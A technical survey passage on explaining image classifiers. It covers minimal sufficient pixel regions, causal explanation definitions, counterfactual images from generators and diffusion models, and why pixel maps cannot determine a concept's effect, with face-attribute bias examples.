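The mask at $a^*$ is an extremal perturbation. If the search succeeds, no smaller mask in $\mathcal{M}$ reaches $f_0$. In practice this is less certain, because the search covered only six areas, from 5 to 80 percent of the picture. The true minimum may lie between two of them, and gradient descent can miss the best mask of a given size. The method no longer has to balance terms in the objective against each other, but someone still has to choose the level $f_0$, the smoothness and the blur.

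Fixing the area also lets researchers plot the score against the amount of the picture that is visible. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 percent scored higher than the whole photograph. Fong and colleagues found that, for 98.45 percent of the ImageNet validation images, increasing the area never lowered the score as long as the area stayed below $a^*$.

### Sufficient subsets of single pixels

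The masks so far are smooth blobs. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, drop smoothness altogether and look for sets of individual pixels, which they call sufficient input subsets. For a threshold $\tau$, they want a collection of non-overlapping sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that meets three conditions:

1. Each set alone is enough, so $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$ when average values replace all the other pixels.
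2. No smaller set inside $S_k$ is enough.
3. The pixels left over after removing every set in the collection are not enough.

In the second condition, a set is "minimal" if every pixel in it is necessary, even if a smaller set exists. In the two-dog picture, a large dog and a small dog can each provide a minimal set, but only the small dog's could be the smallest.

The procedure tries removing each pixel, permanently removes the one whose removal lowers the score least, and repeats until no pixels are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches $\tau$. To find another set, it hides the first set and starts again. Each set satisfies a weaker version of the second condition: removing any single pixel lowers the score below $\tau$, but removing several together might still leave it at or above $\tau$.

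Finding one set in a picture of $p$ pixels takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs of the classifier, or about 525,000 for a 32×32 picture and 1.26 billion for a 224×224 one. For larger pictures, Carter and colleagues later used gradients to choose which pixels to remove, many at a time. The sets found this way are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

### A causal definition, and why the minimum is hard to find

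Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reach nearly the same definition from the theory of causation. They start from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of what makes a fact an explanation of an outcome, given a set of situations that might be the actual one. It has four conditions:

1. In each of those situations where the fact and the outcome both hold, some part of the fact is at least part of a cause of the outcome.
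2. Making the fact true would bring about the outcome in every one of those situations.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do.
4. The fact and the outcome both hold in at least one of the situations.

For a picture, the facts concern which pixels are visible, and the outcome is that the classifier returns its original label. If every pixel starts hidden, then under this definition an explanation is a set of pixels that restores the label when revealed and contains no smaller set that also restores it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) calls this a minimal sufficient pixel set.

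"Causal" has a narrow meaning here. Chockler and colleagues treat pixels as causally independent, since covering a bus's front tyre doesn't change the pixels of its rear tyre. That is correct for pixels, but in a face, grey hair and wrinkled skin share a cause, the person's age. This causal model has no variable for age, so it can represent hiding the hair but not making the person younger.

The definition also gives an empty explanation when the fully hidden picture already has the right label. This is rare with a thousand labels, but a classifier that only chooses between "male" and "female" must give one of them to the fully hidden picture, so the explanation for every face with that label is empty. Kelly and colleagues make a related point about brain scans, where a region can help explain "tumour" but is less informative for "no tumour", which concerns an absence.

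Confirming that a set of pixels is minimal is hard because it may involve checking every smaller set inside it, and a set of 2,000 pixels has $2^{2000}$ subsets. Testing the removal of each pixel on its own isn't enough, because image classifiers aren't monotonic, meaning that revealing more of a picture can change its label. If they were monotonic, any smaller set that kept the label would still keep it after all but one of the missing pixels were added back, so testing the 2,000 single removals would be enough. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a few visible pixels that a ResNet50 network labels "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changes the label to a young newt, even though the network labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

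This is consistent with the 98.45 percent that Fong and colleagues found, because they compared the best smooth mask at each size. The best mask can keep improving with size even if some additions make a mask worse.

Chockler and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of pixels is minimal is co-NP-complete. Anyone who has a smaller set that keeps the label can quickly show that the first set isn't minimal, but every known method of confirming that a set is minimal takes impossibly long on some pictures. Their program, ReX, therefore approximates a minimal set. It divides the picture into four random rectangles, tests which combinations keep the label, subdivides the rectangles that matter, and averages the results over many random starts to rank the pixels. It then reveals pixels in order of rank until the label returns. The sets it finds cover 3 to 5 percent of the picture on average.

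A region this small may keep the label with little confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a photograph scores 0.6 for "washbasin" and its sufficient set scores 0.04, which is enough only because every other label scores lower. They therefore define a complete explanation as a minimal set that keeps the label when shown alone and changes it when removed. In the two-dog picture, this set again includes parts of both dogs. They also look for sets that reproduce the original confidence. With ReX's ranking, the sets that kept the label covered about 4 percent of the picture on average, while those that matched the confidence covered about 53 percent.

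The label a classifier gives after a complete explanation is removed is also informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the explanation lay mainly around the muzzle, and removing it changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The classifier used that region to distinguish a colobus from a guenon, and could still identify a monkey without it.

### Subsets that mean nothing to people

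When the region doesn't have to be smooth, the pixels that are sufficient for a prediction often don't look like anything. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5 percent of the pixels was enough for 99 percent confidence. When they kept only the 5 percent of pixels that lasted longest in the backward procedure, one network was right 92.5 percent of the time, the same as on whole photographs. Four people who saw 100 pictures reduced in this way were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 94 percent on complete pictures.

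On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9 percent of the picture to reach 90 percent confidence. The pixels that were enough for "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. Those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence where people see nothing relevant.

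Carter and colleagues argue that these scattered pixels, unlike the swirls on the cup, carry real information. They altered none of the pixels they kept, and they tested the claim by training new networks on only the 5 percent subsets. These networks classified the corresponding subsets of new photographs with almost no loss of accuracy, while networks trained on a random 5 percent of pixels reached only about 50 percent accuracy.

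The reply is good but incomplete. Isolated pixels on a flat background form sharp contrasts that weren't in the photograph, even if every visible pixel is original. In the retraining test, the pixels kept depend on the label the first network predicted, so the arrangement of the gaps may give away that label, and random gaps don't control for this. The bamboo and the plates are easier to accept because they are recognisable things that do accompany pandas and pizzas.

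A smoothness penalty keeps out artefacts but also rules out any scattered evidence that the network uses. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking regions can persuade people that a classifier works as intended when it doesn't. A smooth mask on a panda's face shows that the face is sufficient for the label, but the network could still have reached that label from the bamboo.

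### One picture, many sufficient regions

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) measured how often a picture has several sufficient regions. It divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal combinations that kept at least 90 percent of the classifier's original confidence. About 30 percent of the photographs had more than one such combination, where two combinations counted as different if they shared at most one patch. The true share may well be higher, because the search didn't test every combination and patches this large can't separate small details.

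In a photograph from Chockler and colleagues, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to predict "bus", and so is the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one. A program that reports a single region will return one of these, depending on how it searches. Kelly and colleagues, however, found no images with more than one such region in their collections of brain scans and skin lesions.

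The regions also vary between networks. Carter and colleagues showed the 5 percent subsets that one network classified with 94.8 percent accuracy to a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The second network classified 25.8 percent of them correctly.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, a 2026 method that searches for a soft mask whose visible part preserves a chosen output. It compared two networks of different design, the vision transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. Overlap here is the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers, so identical masks score 1. For masks that preserve the probability of the label, *What Pixels Are Enough?* gives these averages:

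| Masks compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different random starts of the search | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different random starts of the search | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 against ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 |

The first two rows rule out an unstable search as the main cause of the disagreement in the third. The masks also preserved each network's output about equally well, so the disagreement doesn't arise simply because one network's masks were worse. It is still uncertain how much of the difference comes from the evidence each network uses in ordinary photographs, because SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of blur and a distorted copy of the same picture, and two networks may react differently to that filling.

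### Reading a region as the reason

When the left dog alone keeps the label, the test shows that the left dog is enough for the label, but not that it was the reason for the label in the full picture. With both dogs visible, the network may have used both of them and the grass. Keeping the label takes 4 percent of a picture, while keeping the confidence takes 53 percent, which suggests that much more of a photograph usually affects the output than the smallest region contains.

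The difficulty is greater for a property spread over a face. If a classifier labeled faces "attractive" purely by skin tone, a small patch of forehead, cheek or neck would be enough to keep the label. If the search returned the cheek, a reader would conclude that the classifier looks at cheeks. The smallest destroying region would have to cover nearly all the visible skin, which would suggest that the classifier responds to faces in general. Both regions would meet the search's criteria, but neither would reveal that the classifier used skin tone.

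These methods are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected. If the classifier still predicts "cancer" when everything but the ruler is replaced, and does so across different replacements, that is strong evidence of a fault. If the search returns a patch of the lesion instead, the classifier may still be using the ruler, because the ruler could be a second sufficient region that the search didn't report.

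## The smallest change that alters a prediction

Covering part of a photograph shows how the classifier's prediction changes without that part. This is less useful when a face scores just below the cut-off for "attractive", because the reason may be a feature the face lacks. A smallest-change counterfactual, the version of the image that changes the prediction with the least alteration, can reveal the missing feature because the search for it can add things to the image as well as remove them.

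Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions about people. A bank might tell an unsuccessful applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, the method looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x').$$

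The first term measures how far the output is from the desired output $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the original. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had a predicted score of −0.77, where 0 is the average. In the nearest input with an average prediction, the exam score was 33.4 instead of 28, the earlier grades were 3.4 instead of 3.3, and the student's race was white instead of Black. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race.

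Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on. In their results, the same network produced counterfactuals that changed the race of Black students but never of white students.

Race was easy to change here because it was one of three numbers that went into the network. A photograph has no such number.

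### Why the nearest image looks unchanged

With photographs, the same search tends to find an image that people can't tell from the original. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A common choice for $d$ is the sum of the squared differences, which gives these distances for three possible changes:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file | 2.3 |
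| One black pixel turns white | 3 |
| A smile alters 2,000 pixels by 0.3 in each colour | 540 |

Nobody would notice the first change, but it can have a large effect on the output. Suppose a linear classifier has weights with an average size of 0.01. If each of the image's 150,528 values moves by 1/255 in the direction that favours the other label, that label's raw score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. After the usual conversion to probabilities, this is enough to raise the other label from 0.20 to 0.99.

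Deep networks aren't linear, but they are vulnerable to much the same trick. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search for a counterfactual can turn into an adversarial attack. One such attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount. Wachter and colleagues had already called the adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought counterfactuals for photographs would remain unreliable until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

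An adversarial example satisfies the definition, since it is a nearby image with a different label, but people learn nothing from it about beaks, smiles or skin. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that favours changing only a few variables. This works well for loan applications, but changing a few pixels doesn't produce a smile. Oueslati and colleagues note that training the classifier to resist tiny changes makes counterfactuals more meaningful but often makes the classifier significantly less accurate. Such training also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a classifier that somebody else has already built.

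Most methods for photographs therefore leave the classifier alone and restrict the images that the search can return.

### Copying regions from a real photograph

The bird method of Goyal, Wu and colleagues takes every change from a photograph of the other species. It makes the change inside the network. The earlier layers, $\phi$, turn a photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers, and the later layers turn the grid into a label. If $I$ is the photograph to explain and $I'$ is one of the other species, the edited grid is

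$$\phi(I^*)=(1-a)\circ\phi(I)+a\circ P\,\phi(I').$$

The list $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. $P$ rearranges the cells of $I'$, so a cell from anywhere in the second photograph can go anywhere in the first. The minimum-edit problem is to find the $a$ with the fewest 1s that gives the edited grid the other species' label.

For the bird classifier the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single replacements and about 2.8 million pairs of replacements. Goyal and colleagues avoid testing all the combinations by using a greedy search:

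1. Try every single replacement and run the later layers on each result.
2. Keep the replacement that most increases the probability of the other species.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

The search took 5.3 replacements on average when the two species were similar and 7.4 when the second species was chosen at random. The selected cells lay on the bird 97 percent of the time, which suggests that this classifier mostly used the bird and not its surroundings. The choice of second photograph mattered little within a species, as the best cell to replace was the same 78 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 42 percent when the second species changed, which is reasonable because the features that separate an auklet from a cormorant may not separate it from other birds.

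The edited grid doesn't correspond to any real photograph, and some edits make no anatomical sense. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found that the two cells showed the same body part in only 8.3 percent of replacements. Their version favours replacements between matching parts and can draw on several photographs of the other species. It raised the figure to 35.3 percent and reduced the average number of replacements from 5.5 to 3.9.

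Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the selected regions could teach people to identify birds. The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a participant practised on nine photographs of two species and then identified five more from memory. After a wrong answer during practice, the participant received one of three kinds of feedback. One kind used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions using a network's gradients and internal responses.

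| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct in the test (%) |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09 |
| Grad-CAM highlights | 74.29 |
| Regions from the counterfactual | 78.77 |

The evidence for an advantage is weak. The difference from no explanation reached only an 87 percent confidence level, and the difference from Grad-CAM only 51 percent. Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger study with 25 crowd workers and 155 pairs of species. Participants scored 76.7 percent with Goyal and colleagues' regions and 80.5 percent with Vandenhende and colleagues' own better-matched regions. The scores were further apart, at 64.3 and 82.1 percent, on photographs that the researchers had picked because their method matched parts much better in them.

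These studies measured how well people learned about birds, not how well they understood the classifier. An image region can teach people how two species differ simply by showing the difference. Faces would be harder to interpret, because copying a cheek from another person's photograph also copies the skin tone, wrinkles, make-up and lighting.

### Adding what is missing

A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient has a cough and a fever but no chills or sputum. Doctors call the missing symptoms pertinent negatives. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to classifiers. It defines a pertinent positive as a minimal part of the input that is enough for the label, much like a smallest sufficient region, and a pertinent negative as a minimal addition that would change the label.

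Their simplest example is a handwritten 3. A short horizontal line at the top would make the classifier read it as a 5, so the absence of that line is part of the explanation for "3". The digits are white on black, so adding something just means brightening pixels. Let $M(x')$ be the lead of the best other label over the original label on an altered image $x'$. The search for a pertinent negative looks for an addition $\delta$ that minimises

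$$-c\,\min\{M(x+\delta),\kappa\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards a change of label, up to the point where the new label's score leads the original's by $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digit-like images well, so a large error suggests that the altered image no longer looks like a digit.

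Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial attacks can add and remove at the same time, while their own search for a pertinent negative can only add. This restriction makes sense on a black background. But in a colour photograph, no pixel value means "nothing here", and brightening the pixels of a face doesn't add anything people would recognise.

### Changing named attributes

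Luss and colleagues solved this problem by redefining addition. In their method, CEM-MAF, adding something to a face means increasing a named attribute, such as makeup, without decreasing any other. Each attribute has a function $g_i$ that gives a higher value when the attribute is more clearly present. A generator, $D$, turns a list of numbers $z'$ into a realistic face $x'=D(z')$. To find a pertinent negative, the method minimises

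$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x)-g_i(x'),0\}+\beta\lVert g(x')\rVert_1-c\,\min\{M(x'),\kappa\}+\eta\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\nu\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term penalises losing any attribute the face already had, and the second keeps the number of attributes low. The third rewards a change of label, as before. The last two keep the new face close to the original in its pixels and in the generator's numbers, where $z$ stands for the original face.

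For a pertinent positive, the method divides the picture into 200 superpixels and chooses a mask $m$ that leaves some of them visible. If $x_m$ is the masked picture, the objective is

$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x_m)-g_i(x),0\}+\beta\lVert m\rVert_1-c\,\min\{-M(x_m),\kappa\}.$$

Here the first term discourages masks that seem to introduce new attributes, the second penalizes visible superpixels, and the reward is for keeping the original label.

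Luss and colleagues tested CEM-MAF on a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. They chose eleven attributes for the explanations: high cheekbones, narrow eyes, oval face, bags under the eyes, heavy makeup, lipstick, bangs, and grey, brown, black or blonde hair. They left out age, sex and smiling because an explanation that used them would only repeat the predicted class.

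In one example, the classifier labelled a face as a young, smiling man. Adding makeup, bangs and some brown hair changed the label to an old, smiling woman. Luss and colleagues conclude that the lack of makeup and bangs explains "male" and that the single hair colour explains "young". This division is their interpretation, because the three additions changed both parts of the label together. When they instead defined the smallest change as the one that adds the fewest attributes, a single addition to the same face changed the same classifier's label to a young man who wasn't smiling.

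The attribute functions are a further source of error. They are small networks, each trained on 10,000 faces, and their accuracy on test images ranged from 93.5 percent for grey hair to 63.7 percent for oval face. "Oval face" nonetheless appears in two of the five main examples. The search is also only penalized for removing attributes, so it can still do so, and in another example it removed a woman's bangs to get the label "male".

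Luss and colleagues compared the pertinent positives with the regions chosen by LIME and Grad-CAM, on faces and on photographs of skin lesions:

| Images | Method | Average superpixels shown | Label kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 16.0 | 100 |
| Faces | LIME | 75.1 | 30 |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 30 |
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 66.7 | 100 |
| Skin lesions | LIME | 108.3 | 100 |
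| Skin lesions | Grad-CAM | 95.6 | 50 |

CEM-MAF reaches 100 percent by design because it keeps revealing superpixels until the original label returns. The small number of superpixels it needs for faces is more informative. A person still has to interpret these pertinent positives, since the method only marks patches of the image. Luss and colleagues say that patches of skin seem to explain age and patches of hair seem to explain sex.

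They also asked 200 people who worked in information technology to rate explanations of the face classifier, 100 in each of two surveys. Each person rated 24 pairs of explanations on a five-point scale, scoring how useful the first was and then how much the second added. CEM-MAF scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM. The second survey showed that this advantage came mainly from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. One way the comparison favoured pertinent negatives was that they came with words such as "makeup", while the other explanations left people to interpret a picture. The ratings measured how well people felt they understood the classifier, not whether they could predict what it would do with a new face.

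### An explanation in attributes is not an average effect

CEM-MAF's explanations consist of makeup, hair colour and cheekbones, which are high-level concepts, yet Dash and colleagues list it among the methods that miss such concepts. Their criticism that these methods don't let anyone study fairness with respect to a chosen concept is more convincing.

An auditor might want to know how much skin tone alone affects the score for "attractive" on average. CEM-MAF doesn't measure this, because it selects which attributes to change separately for each face and looks only for changes that alter the label. The auditor could easily add skin tone to the list of eleven attributes, but it might never appear in an explanation even if it affected the score.

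Imagine that every face starts with a score of 0.30 and needs 0.50 to be labelled "attractive":

| Change | New score | Effect | Chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add makeup | 0.55 | +0.25 | For every face |
| Lighten the skin | 0.52 | +0.22 | Never |

Either change alone alters the label. If both count as equally small, the search selects makeup because it gives the new label a larger lead. An auditor who collected thousands of these explanations would find makeup in all of them and skin tone in none, although lighter skin raises every score by 0.22. Wachter and colleagues described the same gap for race. If an attribute does appear alone in a counterfactual, that is useful evidence that the prediction for that face depends on it, provided the edit changed nothing else.

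### Searching among realistic images

A search can use a generator to produce realistic images and let the classifier's output determine what changes, instead of fixing a list of attributes in advance. StylEx, published in 2021, was an early example. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) describe it as training a new image generator for each classifier and then adjusting the generator's internal style controls. They count the resources needed for that training as a drawback, along with the need for people to label the concepts by hand.

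Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy images into clean ones. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, make a counterfactual as follows:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the photograph.
2. Remove a little of the noise and estimate what the finished picture will look like.
3. Run the classifier on the estimate, and use its gradients to push the picture towards the other label while penalising differences from the original.
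4. Restrict the changes to the places where those gradients are largest, and repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.

The last step selects 5 percent of the picture for smiles and 10 percent for age. MaskDiME is more than 30 times faster than DiME, the diffusion method it builds on.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, work on a compressed version of the photograph and use flow matching, in which a network predicts the direction $v$ that leads towards a realistic image. The classifier's push towards the other label, $u$, may point partly against this direction. CLEAR splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens the parallel part when the two conflict:

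$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{\tau},\,0,\,1\right).$$

The more directly they oppose each other, the larger $\beta$ becomes, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it grows. In a test on smiles, leaving the conflicting part at full strength made the pictures less realistic and changed more attributes. Removing it completely reduced the share of changed labels from 99.6 to 95.6 percent.

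The table gives results on high-resolution CelebA faces. FID compares the statistics of the edited pictures with those of real photographs, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Label changed | Method | Success (%) | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | DiME | 97.0 | 18.1 | 2.63 |
| Smile | MaskDiME | 99.4 | 2.51 | 1.41 |
| Smile | CLEAR | 99.6 | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| Age | DiME | 97.0 | 18.7 | 2.10 |
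| Age | MaskDiME | 99.6 | 4.43 | 1.82 |
| Age | CLEAR | 100.0 | 4.11 | 1.38 |

The pictures have clearly become more realistic, but it is less certain that they have become better explanations. A high success rate is unsurprising when the search follows the classifier's own gradients, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no known correct counterfactuals exist to check the results against.

The last column is also ambiguous. Guo and colleagues describe it as the average number of attributes that changed, while Zeng and colleagues say it counts only attributes other than the target. So when MaskDiME changes a person's apparent age, it also changes an average of about 0.8 or 1.8 other attributes, depending on which description is right.

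Confining edits to a small area also limits what the search can find. CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the final editable region, which it builds around the most relevant 5 percent of the picture for smiles and 12 percent for age, so it couldn't lighten or darken a whole face. If a classifier relied on skin tone, the search would have to find a smaller change that also altered the label, and the result would look like a precise, local explanation.

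### Changes that come from the generator

A realistic generator has learned which properties usually occur together, and this affects the counterfactuals it can produce. C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, is an example. Its generator contains a layer of named concepts, such as "Smiling", that a user can switch on or off. The classifier's gradients determine where the picture may change, and the generator determines what the change looks like.

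Oueslati and colleagues tried to use C-VCE to add beards to pictures of women, a rare combination in CelebA. It succeeded for only 1.27 percent of the pictures, and the rest had no convincing beard. An older diffusion method succeeded for 74.83 percent, although the beards looked pasted on. The classifier could therefore label a woman's face as bearded, and C-VCE failed because its generator tended not to produce bearded women.

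Something similar happened when they changed women's faces to "male". C-VCE kept long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair, but it removed makeup. Oueslati and colleagues say that the edits follow the correlations in the training data. The removal of makeup is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses makeup to recognise women. C-VCE may have removed it only because few men in the generator's training data wear makeup.

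A generator that avoids rare combinations of attributes is a serious problem for studying bias, because many of the important questions involve those combinations. To separate the effect of makeup from the effect of gender, for example, a researcher needs pictures of men with makeup and women without it. If the generator avoids producing them, its counterfactuals will reproduce the confounding they were supposed to remove.

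### Counterfactuals in words

Baia and Cavallaro's method, DeX, explains a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private or public, and does so without generating pictures. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then removes one, two or three of these tags and checks whether the classifier changes its answer from "private" to "public".

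The removal takes place in a shared numerical space for images and text, where similar content has similar coordinates. If $x$ is the photograph's position and $E_T$ gives the position of a piece of text, DeX computes

$$\hat x=x-e_c,\qquad e_c=E_T(\text{prompt with the concept})-E_T(\text{neutral prompt}),$$

after scaling $e_c$ to length 1. The neutral prompt might be "a photo of object". Among the changes that alter the answer, DeX keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between staying close to the original and making the classifier confident in its new answer. It then selects three that differ from one another.

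The result includes words, which can refer to gender. For a photograph of a driving licence, the tags that explain the prediction "private" include "license", "woman" and "issuing agency". But if the prediction changes only when all three are removed, the explanation doesn't show how much "woman" contributed.

Subtracting a word can also affect related concepts. When Baia and Cavallaro removed "baby" from a photograph's position, its similarity to "one year old" fell as well. That is harmless for near-synonyms, but subtracting "woman" might also remove information about lipstick or long hair. DeX also requires a classifier that works from positions in this shared space, so it can't directly explain a network that takes pixels and has its own internal representation.

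### Naming the change

Most generator-based searches return a pair of pictures, and a person has to work out what differs between them. Luss and colleagues faced this problem with their photographs of skin lesions, which had no attribute labels. They trained a generator that describes each lesion with 32 numbers, varied the numbers one at a time and looked at how the pictures changed. They chose ten numbers that seemed to correspond to size, roundness, darkness and border sharpness.

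With these names, the method produced medically sensible explanations. Making one lesion rounder changed its label from melanoma, a skin cancer, to an ordinary mole, and melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. Making a harmless keratosis darker changed its label to melanoma. However, the researchers chose the name "rounder" by looking at how images changed when one number increased. If the same number also softened the colour slightly, the explanation would attribute the effect of both changes to roundness.

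Vandenhende and colleagues tried to name the changed property automatically in images of birds. They trained additional classifiers for 77 properties of body parts, such as a striped wing or a hooked beak, and used them to rank the properties by how much each contributed to a replacement. In one case, the two birds' wings differed in both colour and pattern, and pattern ranked first. The top-ranked property distinguished the two species 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for replacements made by Goyal and colleagues' method. This test only checks whether the property differs between the species, and the classifier being explained may have used a different property of the same wing.

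The same difficulty arises with faces, where more is at stake. In another of Luss and colleagues' examples, the classifier changed its label for a young woman from "not smiling" to "smiling" after the search added makeup and an oval face. They note that raised cheeks can alter a face's shape, but they don't explain the makeup. The classifier may associate makeup with smiling, perhaps because both are more common in photographs of women. Or the generator may have added makeup along with the smile, or the makeup detector may have responded to redder lips. A researcher could start to separate these possibilities by running the classifier on one picture with the makeup but not the smile, and another with the smile but not the makeup.

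## Why a map of pixels does not determine the effect of a concept

To find out how makeup alone affects a classifier's score, a researcher would compare a face with makeup to the same face without it, keeping everything else unchanged. Goyal, Feder and colleagues formally defined the concept effect as the average of this difference over many images. This definition helps explain why even an accurate pixel map of an image can fail to determine the effect of hair colour, skin tone or gender.

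### Setting a concept on and off

The definition starts from a simple model of how images arise:

$$(C_0,\dots,C_k)=h(\epsilon_C),\qquad I=g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\epsilon_I).$$

Each concept $C_i$, such as "moustache", is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The function $h$ determines which concepts occur together, $g$ turns them into an image $I$, and the two $\epsilon$ terms stand for chance. The do-operator, written $do(C_0=1)$, comes from Pearl's work on causes. It overrides the value that $h$ gave to $C_0$, leaves the other concepts as they were, and lets $g$ produce the image. For a classifier $f$, the concept effect is

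$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C_0=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C_0=0)\bigr].$$

It is the average score with the concept switched on in every image, minus the average score with it switched off in every image.

Using the do-operator to add moustaches to photographs differs from collecting photographs of people who have moustaches, almost all of whom would be men. The intervention also puts moustaches on women, an example given by Dash and colleagues. The share of women therefore stays the same and can't account for a change in the score.

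Goyal, Feder and colleagues showed how far the two can diverge, using pictures of a single red or green bar. They trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and varied how often each colour appeared with each orientation. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could change a bar's colour and nothing else, and so calculate the true effect of colour.

| Horizontal bars that are red (%) | Vertical bars that are red (%) | Gap in average score between red and green pictures | Concept effect of colour |
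|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 99 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The classifier in the first row ignores colour. Red and green pictures still differ by 0.21, because more of the red bars are horizontal.

The effect depends on $g$, the process that makes the images. A classifier may respond differently to a car pasted into a set of photographs than to the same car photographed in real traffic. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for pairs such as "bald" and "long hair". Dash and colleagues instead let a change in one concept alter the concepts that depend on it. Suppose ageing a face adds wrinkles, which lower the score by 0.10, and can also turn the hair grey, which lowers it by a further 0.15. Ageing then lowers the score by 0.10 if the hair keeps its colour and by 0.25 if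 it turns grey. An auditor has to decide which of the two to call "the effect of age".

Masking pixels doesn't require $g$, but a 224 by 224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, because each pixel is either kept or removed. CelebA has only 40 annotated attributes, but changing one of them requires a substitute for $g$.

A concept can affect the classifier's output only through the pixels, so the classifier's outputs for every possible picture, together with $g$, would determine every concept effect. But a map summarises only the outputs for one photograph with parts removed, and none of those pictures shows the same person with darker skin.

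### Two classifiers with the same maps

Two hypothetical classifiers receive a photograph of a woman whose long blonde hair fills 100 cells of a fine grid. Classifier A counts the visible cells of hair of any colour, so it responds to length. Classifier B counts only the visible cells of blonde hair. Each gives the label "female" a score of $0.1 + 0.008n$, where $n$ is its count.

| Picture | Score from A | Score from B |
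|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grey over any 50 hair cells | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grey over all the hair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hair dyed brown | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All the hair in this photograph is blonde, so any grey mask removes the same number of cells from both counts. The two classifiers therefore produce the same occlusion map, LIME weights, RISE averages and smallest regions. No other summary of the masked pictures could distinguish the classifiers, because both give each masked picture the same score. But dyeing the hair changes B's score by 0.80 and doesn't change A's.

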